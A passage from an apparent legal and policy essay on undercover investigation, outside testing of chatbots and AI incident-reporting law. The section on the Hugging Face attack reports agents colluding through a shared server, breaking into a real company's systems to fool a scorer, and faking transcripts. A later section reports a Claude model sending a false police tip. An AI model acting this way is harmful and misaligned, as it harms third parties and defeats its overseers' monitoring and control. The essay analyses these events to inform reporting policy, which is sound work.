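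American trade secret law also favours reports of illegality. A 2016 federal statute gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the company called its study a trade secret, an engineer who believed the policy was lawful could not rely on this immunity. The EU directive, by contrast, makes a disclosure that meets its conditions lawful even if it includes trade secrets.

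Confidential reporting to officials is a weaker compromise when a practice is lawful, because a regulator may have no power to act on what it learns. Congress is a sensible recipient of reports under the federal bill because it can change the law, and its members can also make information public. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a leaked history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But relying on a politician who is willing to do this is a poor substitute for giving employees a right to speak themselves.

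The EU directive deals with this problem by letting people go public if an authority does not take appropriate action in time, normally within three months. The "Right to Warn" signatories proposed a similar order, which gives officials a chance to stop a harmful practice without exposing confidential material. But at 20 injuries a year, about five more people would go to hospital during those three months. The directive therefore allows immediate publication when the whistleblower reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively. The last condition would seem to cover an official who has no power over a lawful policy, but only if the engineer can first show that the policy counts as a breach.

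## What undercover investigators and outside testers may do

An employee can read a company's rules, but outsiders often have to pose as someone else, such as a patient, a job applicant or a child with a new account, to find out what they are. The legal questions are how they may get in, how they may record what they see and whether anyone may publish it. Investigators may not know beforehand whether the evidence will show a crime or a lawful practice, so it matters whether the answers depend on which one they find.

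### Getting in

In 1993 the American television network ABC sent seven people with hidden cameras to pose as patients at branches of the Desnick Eye Center. The center performed more than 10,000 cataract operations a year, and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, paid for most of them. The center told the two testers who were too young for Medicare that they did not need surgery, but recommended it to four of the other five. A professor hired by ABC said those four didn't need it either. The center sued ABC for trespass, among other things.

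In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies*, Chief Judge Posner (1995) rejected the trespass claim. He accepted that the center would have turned the testers away if it had known their purpose, but reasoned that consent obtained by deceit is often still valid in law. Otherwise, a restaurant critic who hid their identity would be a trespasser. Posner concluded that the testers had not interfered with the ownership or possession of property, which trespass law protects, as someone would by pretending to be a meter reader to look around a private house. ABC's testers had entered offices open to anyone who wanted an eye examination and had filmed only their own conversations with doctors.

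This reasoning did not depend on whether the surgeons had committed fraud, so the testers still would not have been trespassing if they had found expensive but lawful treatment.

Taking a job is riskier than posing as a customer. In 1992 two ABC reporters used false résumés to get work at Food Lion, a supermarket chain. In a combined three weeks of work, they secretly recorded about 45 hours of footage, some of which appeared to show employees mixing out-of-date beef with fresh beef. Food Lion sued over the reporters' methods rather than for defamation, and a jury awarded it $1,400 for fraud, $1 for trespass, $1 for disloyalty and $5,545,750 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $315,000. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit reduced the whole award to $2 in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999).

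The fraud claim failed because the reporters had never promised to stay and had done the work Food Lion paid them for. One supervisor thought her new recruit would "make a good meat wrapper". The remaining $2 in damages was for filming in areas closed to the public while working against their employer's interests. The judges also refused to award Food Lion damages for sales it lost because of the broadcast. This is especially useful to people who expose lawful practices, because it prevents a company from using a minor trespass to recover its losses from bad publicity.

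### Laws against filming on farms

Farming states responded with laws aimed at this kind of investigation. In 2012 an activist took a job at an Idaho dairy and filmed workers beating cows and dragging one by a chain around her neck. The owner fired the workers, and a court convicted one of them of animal cruelty. Two years later Idaho made it a crime to get onto a farm by lying or to record its operations without the owner's consent, punishable by up to a year in prison. The state's dairy association had drafted the bill. The recording ban made no exception for evidence of a crime, so it would have covered the video that led to the conviction.

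In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), Judges McKeown and Bea disagreed about whether Idaho could punish people for lying to enter an agricultural production facility. McKeown, writing for the majority, held that it could not, because the First Amendment protects a lie that neither causes a legally recognised harm nor brings the liar a material gain. She gave the example of a teenager who books a table at an exclusive restaurant in the name of his mother, a famous journalist. If the restaurant grew its own herbs, the statute would cover it and he could go to prison. Bea thought an owner's right to exclude people for any reason was enough to justify the law.

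The court also struck down the recording ban, under which a visitor could film a vineyard's art collection but not its winemaking. It upheld Idaho's bans on lying to obtain a farm's records and on lying to get a job with the intention of injuring the farm.

The last rule could be harder on people who expose lawful practices. Someone who films a crime can say they only want officials to enforce the law, but someone who films a lawful practice often hopes that customers will stop buying, which looks more like intent to cause economic harm. However, McKeown wrote that not every reporter hired under false pretences intends to harm the employer, and that the state has to prove this intent.

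Iowa repeatedly rewrote its law on undercover investigations until the courts accepted it. *Eighth Circuit Reverses District Court* (Jensen) traces four statutes passed between 2012 and 2021. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (Colloton, 2021), the Eighth Circuit upheld the ban on entering a farm under false pretences but struck down the ban on lying in a job application, because it covered lies too trivial to affect hiring. By then Iowa had passed a narrower version that required intent to cause harm. The Eighth Circuit upheld that version in January 2024, along with a 2021 law against recording while trespassing.

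On April 23, 2026, the court rejected another challenge to the 2021 law. Campaigners wanted to keep filming in places open to the public after the owner had told them to leave but had not told them to stop recording. The judges answered that owners do not give up control of their property by opening it to the public (quoted in *Filming While Trespassing Is Not Protected by First Amendment*, 2026). Simpson (2026) reports in *PETA Strikes Out in Challenge to Iowa “Ag Gag” Law* that a first offence carries up to two years in prison and a second up to five.

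North Carolina used civil damages instead of prison. Its 2015 law let an employer claim $5,000 a day from someone who took a job for another purpose, secretly recorded or copied documents, and then used the material disloyally. In *PETA v. North Carolina Farm Bureau Federation* (2023), the Fourth Circuit pointed out that a reporter could copy and film freely if she kept the results to herself, and that publishing praise was unlikely to count as disloyal. The court barred the state from applying the law to newsgathering but left its other uses alone. It also acknowledged that it had "guessed wrong" about North Carolina law in *Food Lion*, because the state's supreme court later rejected such a broad claim for disloyalty. The US Supreme Court declined to review the 2023 ruling that October, according to the ABA Journal.

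| State | Can the state punish lying to get in? | Can it punish lying to get a job? | Can it punish the recording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No | Yes, if the applicant intends to injure the farm | No |
| Iowa | Yes | Yes, if the lie matters to hiring and the applicant intends harm | Yes, if the person is trespassing |
| North Carolina | Not decided separately | Not decided separately | Not when an employee is gathering news |

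*Fielding the Truth* (Colwell, 2026) describes a split between Iowa's appeals court and three others that have struck down similar laws. The Idaho and Iowa rulings are close, however, on lies told to get a job. The employee who filmed Hy-Line's grinder in 2009 might risk prosecution in either state today, depending on what they said to get the job and what they hoped to achieve with the film. None of these rulings gives investigators a general right to lie to gain access just because the evidence they find shows a crime.

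### Recording conversations

Whether a secret recording is legal can depend on its purpose. US federal law lets people secretly record their own conversations unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Wisconsin, where some of the Desnick testers went, also forbade recording for the purpose of "other injurious acts". Posner thought legislators could hardly have meant that to include publicizing Medicare fraud. A company that had broken no law would have a better argument that the exposure was injurious, but it might still lose.

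Oregon law generally requires a person to tell everyone in a conversation that they are recording, but makes an exception for felonies that endanger human life, according to Straight Arrow News' *Appeals court rejects challenge to Oregon ban on secret recordings*. A reporter could therefore secretly record such a felony, but not two managers discussing a dangerous practice that no law forbids. Recording someone illegally can lead to up to 364 days in jail and a $6,250 fine, according to The Hill's *Project Veritas’s challenge to Oregon secret recording law turned away*.

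Project Veritas, a conservative group that secretly records journalists and others, challenged Oregon's ban on unannounced audio recordings. In January 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the law by ten votes to two. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects recording for newsgathering. But it applied a less demanding test because it considered the law neutral about what people say, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Oregon’s Ban on Unannounced Audio Recordings*. The dissenters, quoted in the Missoula Current, thought the law was not neutral because it had an exception for law enforcement matters. On October 6, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to take the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Decline to Hear Project Veritas Challenge of Oregon Law* (2025).

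The majority said reporters could still go undercover and describe what they had seen and heard. They could also film without capturing conversations, according to the ABA Journal's *Oregon law barring secret audio recordings does not violate First Amendment*. Silent film would be enough to document a grinder but nearly useless for documenting a company's reasons, because people mostly explain those in words, which they can later deny having said.

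California, home to many AI companies, also generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Its exceptions cover gathering evidence of certain crimes, including bribery, extortion and violent felonies. They would not cover an undercover employee who secretly recorded a meeting about a lawful chatbot policy.

### Publishing what somebody else recorded

In 1993 an unknown person illegally intercepted a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union. The union was in a pay dispute with the school board, and one official talked about going to board members' homes to "blow off their front porches". Someone left a tape of the call in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who passed it to a radio host, and the host broadcast it. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected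 the broadcast, because the host had played no part in the interception and the subject was of public concern.

Two of the six justices joined the majority on narrower grounds, giving weight to the threat of violence. If the tape had contained only tough but lawful bargaining, there might not have been five votes to protect it. The ruling also does not protect the person who made the recording.

Australia's High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. Farm Transparency International, an animal protection group, used this freedom to challenge a New South Wales law against publishing footage from cameras that trespassers had installed. The law has no general exception for the public interest. In August 2022 the High Court upheld it by four votes to three for cases where the footage shows a lawful activity and the publisher was complicit in the trespass.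 The court did not decide whether the law is valid when the footage shows a crime or when the publisher had nothing to do with the trespass.

In a later case, members of the same group secretly filmed inside a goat slaughterhouse in Victoria. In 2024 a federal judge ordered the group to pay A$130,000 for trespass but did not ban publication. In August 2025 an appeals court ruled that the group held the copyright in the footage on trust for the slaughterhouse company, which could then use its ownership to suppress the film. Courts might be slower to hand over footage of a serious crime than footage of a lawful practice, given the old English principle that nobody can keep iniquity confidential.

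### Accounts that pose as children

Outsiders can test a chatbot without entering the company's premises. The Wall Street Journal's April 2025 story on sexual roleplay by Meta's chatbots drew on hundreds of test conversations, and testers posed as children in some of them. Meta called the tests manufactured and hypothetical, but restricted sexual roleplay for accounts registered to minors.

Attorneys general use the same method. New Mexico's investigators created accounts posing as children before the state sued Meta, and again before it sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in 2024. Snap replied that the investigators had themselves searched for accounts with suggestive names, so its app had not led their fictional 14-year-old to suspicious adults. If so, the test was still evidence that dangerous accounts existed, but weaker evidence that Snapchat steered children towards them. Testers can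 reduce such disputes by keeping complete logs, including conversations in which nothing went wrong.

A tester who gives a false age usually breaks the company's terms of service. Meta and OpenAI require people to give accurate information when they register, and OpenAI's terms also forbid users from bypassing its protective measures. The company can close the account or, in principle, sue for breach of contract. For years testers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access.

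In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), two researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. A federal judge in Washington held that merely violating a website's terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to dispute. The following year, in Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police officer who had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money. It held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper.

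Van Buren helps a tester who opens an ordinary account under a false age, since the account gives access only to what any user can see. However, the justices did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer system off limits. Continuing after a company objects is riskier. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had violated the act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop, much as a person can trespass under Iowa law by staying after the owner withdraws permission.

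Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. It has also said that creating fictional accounts on housing or hiring websites, in breach of the sites' terms, is not enough to justify federal charges. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and the department can change it.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

A legal safe harbour would protect testers who follow agreed rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could use temporary accounts to study the platform in the public interest. Facebook did not adopt the proposal. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI. They wanted companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers and also not to suspend their accounts, since a suspension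 can end a study even without a lawsuit. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

By 2026 the main new protections for outside testers were voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits its signatories not to retaliate against approved outside evaluators who meet conditions such as not misusing personal data. Meta refused to sign it. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, released a standard promise, which other companies can adopt, to protect AI researchers.

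Needing the company's approval is a problem for anyone who tests a product by posing as a child. A company that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them better than ordinary users, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions during official tests. A reporter who asks permission also gives the company time to prepare. One solution is for an independent body to register testers and reveal their identities to the company only after the test.

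The wording can also leave out lawful harm. The Justice Department's policy covers finding and fixing a "security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot that flirts with a child because its developer's rules allow it is working as intended and has no security flaw. A safe harbour would protect someone who found this only if it covered harmful behaviour of any kind.

Companies have good reasons to resist a very broad promise. Someone looking for help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a company may not be able to tell the difference from the chat alone. Some tests also break laws that no company can waive, such as those against creating child abuse images. In November 2025 the British government proposed making it legal for authorised bodies to test whether AI models can produce such images.

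### What testing from outside can show

A test account shows what a chatbot says but not why. When the Wall Street Journal published its test results, outsiders could not tell whether Meta had permitted the chatbots' conversations or its safeguards had failed. The internal standards document that Reuters obtained four months later partly settled this, because it expressly allowed romantic conversations with children. Without the document, Meta could have called the results a malfunction and promised to fix it.

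A small test also cannot establish how often something happens. Meta said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days. At that rate, someone who collected 300 typical responses would have only about a 6% chance of seeing any. After 300 independent responses without a problem, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Reporters therefore steer conversations towards the danger, which shows what is possible but not what is typical. Meta's figure gives a rate, but even a tiny percentage of a very large number of responses can affect many children.

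Some practices can't be detected from a chatbot's responses. A test account would not have revealed OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, and faking a threat to find it might have sent officers to someone's home. A tester also could not have seen the contractors reading prompts for Project Lily. Of these three practices, only Meta's was visible from outside, and only in part.

### When is the deception justified?

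Many journalists regard deception as a last resort. The code of the US Society of Professional Journalists advises against undercover methods unless open ones will not yield information vital to the public. Some editors are stricter. In 1977 the Chicago Sun-Times secretly bought a bar, called it the Mirage, and documented city inspectors taking bribes there. The Pulitzer Prize board decided against honouring the resulting series after some members objected to the deception.

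On one view, only serious wrongdoing can justify undercover deception. People who are deceived lose the chance to refuse, and those who work beside an undercover reporter may feel betrayed by someone they trusted. Companies that obey the law, and their employees, have a much stronger claim not to be deceived than people hiding a serious wrong. If activists may deceive anyone whose lawful business they dislike, then opponents of abortion may deceive clinics just as animal campaigners may deceive farms.

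This is a good reason for restraint, but it does not show that deception is justified only when the wrongdoing is illegal. A sexual conversation with a chatbot does a child the same harm whether or not a statute covers it, and an industry may have helped to keep the practice lawful. It seems better to ask how serious the harm is, whether there was evidence of it beforehand and whether an honest method would have worked. In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok offers another useful test, which is whether the deceiver could openly defend the deception to reasonable people, including those deceived. A campaigner would fail this test if they could not accept the same method from an opponent.

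Test accounts are usually easier to justify than undercover jobs, because the reporter misleads a company and its software, and no colleague confides in them. The deception is harder to defend when it draws in real people, such as strangers on a social network or staff who respond to what looks like a suicidal child. The people in undercover footage also deserve more care when the practice is lawful. The worker sorting chicks at Hy-Line was doing the job as the company had designed it, and viewers did not need to see the worker's face to understand what the grinder did.

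## Which AI incidents must be reported

Outside testers can talk to a released chatbot, but they can't see what an unreleased model does inside the company building it. The public usually learns of an incident there only if the company discloses it. OpenAI disclosed its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but a California official later said the company had not been required to report it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

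OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks asks an agent to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a string of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents with fewer safeguards than its released products have. It kept each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have been impossible.

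The sandboxes shared one service, a server called Artifactory from which agents could install software. On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task used the server to leave messages for other agents. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

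Within hours the agents worked out how to forge the flags. But they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers. One agent reasoned that this was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, while others refused to take part. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

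Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, that staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and that the company disclosed the incident on July 21. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

There had been earlier warnings. An agent left its first note on Artifactory on May 12, and an OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out the server. Security staff rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the message board.

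### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
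2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

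The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, and nobody was injured in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack comes closest to the second kind, because the law lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape as causes of catastrophe, but it fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but the third kind requires that the loss of control cause harm.

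The remaining category is the fourth, deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through its conditions and found it "far from clear" whether reporting was required.

They pointed out that the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On August 26, METR reported that agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such fakes, all of them small. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to deceive an automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.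 But a forged transcript also misleads any employee who later reads it, so the agents' motive may not determine whether the incident must be reported.

Commentators also disagree about the exemption for evaluations. KQED reported that it expressly excludes from reporting the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena reply that OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking of a set target and, as far as they knew, did not plan for an attack on a real company. The wording supports their reading, because the exemption covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.

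They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited and almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds some risk. But OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot" and said it shows that agents can take dangerous actions without human direction. The company would find it awkward to tell a judge that the same event demonstrated no material increase in risk.

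The argument for a duty to report was therefore weak in July and much stronger by the end of August. By then, more than 15 days had passed since OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The statute lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, but does not make clear when the 15-day period starts if evidence of deception emerges later.

### The August 10 hearing

Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He had already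 told the committees that the AI companies' recent disclosures were voluntary. But OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he could not yet legally classify the incident.

Snow did not explain his conclusion. Bauer-Kahan's questions to him were about deaths, injuries and the billion dollars. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, also described the duty only in terms of harm and left out deception. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked transcripts. His answer is good evidence of how the state was applying SB 53, but not a considered ruling on the fourth category.

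His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, which can happen to any company, but less convincing when an AI company's own models carry out the intrusion.

Bauer-Kahan thought the law left "gaping holes". She also said that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce, and the reporting requirements support her view. A report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The public cannot request these reports under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with the companies'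 names removed.

Voluntary disclosure has its own gaps, because the company decides what to disclose. OpenAI let the METR team examine the period from June 26 to July 13 but excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation, so the team could not assess why the warnings in May had led to so little action. Mission Local also notes a Reuters report that connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

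Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told the site that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, because that bill would have required a report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted autonomously without a user's request or a developer's controls failed critically. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same objection as under SB 53.

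### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so they leave the same doubt about deception. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident, but its law does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it would not have required any report in July.

The EU's AI Act uses a different term. Under Article 3(49), a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

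- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is broader than SB 53's in most respects, since harm to one person's health or indirect harm can qualify. But it has no category for a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone.

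The applicable article depends on the product. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, adds deadlines. A company has five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, once it knows its model was involved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls the code's commitment on serious incidents the most operationally detailed EU instrument on the subject.

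The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit. OpenAI might object that the model mainly responsible was never on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had released, also took part. Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. OpenAI may have filed a report without the public knowing, since the AI Office does not routinely publish them. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

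Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It normally requires a report within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has applied since August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, so it has had little practical effect. Even without the postponement, it would not have covered an internal hacking test.

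### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that "could" get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

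The word "could" improves on SB 53 because it would cover some events before they did any harm. But the definition requires a third party, so it might not have covered the agent that left messages for other agents on OpenAI's own server in May, although that was the clearest early warning of what happened in July. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

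Some critics saw a commercial motive. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Darren Kimura worried about smaller competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI had raised the same concern a year earlier, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails".

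A self-interested proposal can still be good. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who often criticizes OpenAI, found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because policymakers are still getting used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

The legislature had little time to respond. Its session ended on August 31, and a California bill must be in print for 72 hours before the final vote. When Mission Local wrote about SB 53 in September, it described the original reporting categories and mentioned no amendment. Newsom's office told the site that the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve. But SB 53's annual review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

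### A false tip to the police

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

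SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody was hurt, and although a false tip deceives the police, the fourth category covers only deception against the developer. Haiku models are also Anthropic's smallest, so this one may not have used enough computing power in training to count as a frontier model. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold but does not require it. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, had told the August hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's own break-ins was not a frontier model and that legislators might need to lower the threshold.

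The EU's definition would not cover the tip either, unless it had led to something worse, such as a wrongful arrest. Knowingly giving the police false information is a crime in Pennsylvania, but nothing indicates that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it.

In cases like this, a duty to tell the people affected would be more useful than a duty to tell the state. If Anthropic had told the police about the tip, they could have discarded it immediately. California already requires a hacked company to notify people whose personal data was exposed, so Hugging Face might have had to notify its users if the agents had taken such data. But OpenAI had no clear duty under SB 53 to report its part in the attack.

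However, a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies detect incidents sooner. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed its own, and it found three. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a company that rarely checks its logs can report long after an incident and still meet the deadline, which is a good argument for the monitoring duty OpenAI proposed.

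### What a lower threshold would cost

Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose safety or security failures. Many of these would be near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The table applies this test and the existing rules to three events, ignoring when the laws took effect.

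| Rule | Message board seen in late May | Attack on Hugging Face | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's proposed definition | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Arnold and Llerena's test | Yes | Yes | Probably |

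Their best argument is that the fourth category of SB 53 is circular. A company must decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether to report, but officials want reports partly so that somebody will investigate those questions. A rule that covered the message board could have alerted senior staff and the state to it several weeks before the attack, though nobody can say whether they would have understood it.

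Cost is a real objection if every report leads to a full investigation, because no state emergency office could investigate every odd event as thoroughly as recent cases have required. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI's outside advisers were going through billions of agent actions. The METR team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though it described the agents as often unreliable. It used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

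A short notice takes far less work. If each one took a full working day to write, reporting the roughly 80 losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit would occupy one employee for about four months, which OpenAI can easily afford.

METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a law that required companies to report every attempt would bury the serious cases. A better threshold might be whether an agent crossed a boundary, for example by leaving its sandbox, entering someone else's system or altering its own logs. The message board would have met this threshold because the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Arnold and Llerena would let companies file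 a simple notice at first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem.

Secrecy protects some information that would be dangerous to publish, such as an unfixed software flaw. But it also keeps other developers from learning about incidents. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI's disclosure was public. If OpenAI had reported only to the state in confidence, Anthropic might not have known to look.

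Companies may also disclose less if they fear blame. OpenAI disclosed more than California thought the company had to, and the state sued it four months after the attack. The suit may well be justified, but other companies will have noticed it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A reporting duty for every developer would help, because an honest company would no longer stand out. But it could also make companies less eager to look for problems, unless the law required them to.

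### How pilots report near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had taken their clearance to approach as permission to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

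The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and a NASA analyst may call to ask for details. NASA then removes the names, sends the reporter a receipt and adds the report to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it.

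The FAA normally does not fine or suspend a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, provided the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A similar system for AI could take reports from individual engineers. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May could have described it to a neutral body without first persuading managers that it mattered. The body could then have warned other developers to check their own package servers.

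Some features of aviation incident reporting would be difficult to copy for AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier AI developers, so removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity. Pilots also have a personal interest in preventing the next crash, while an AI company may be willing to let a rival repeat its mistakes. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so the state would have to offer a different incentive to report, such as a promise not to use a report as evidence against the person or company that filed it. Prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained elsewhere. Voluntary reports also would not show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people do not report.

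The aviation rules also suggest how to separate confidential from compulsory reporting. Airlines must report crashes to a separate federal board, and NASA's confidential programme was never meant to replace crash investigations. Under similar rules for AI, OpenAI's staff could have reported the message board in confidence, but the company would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face openly.

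## What public incident databases record

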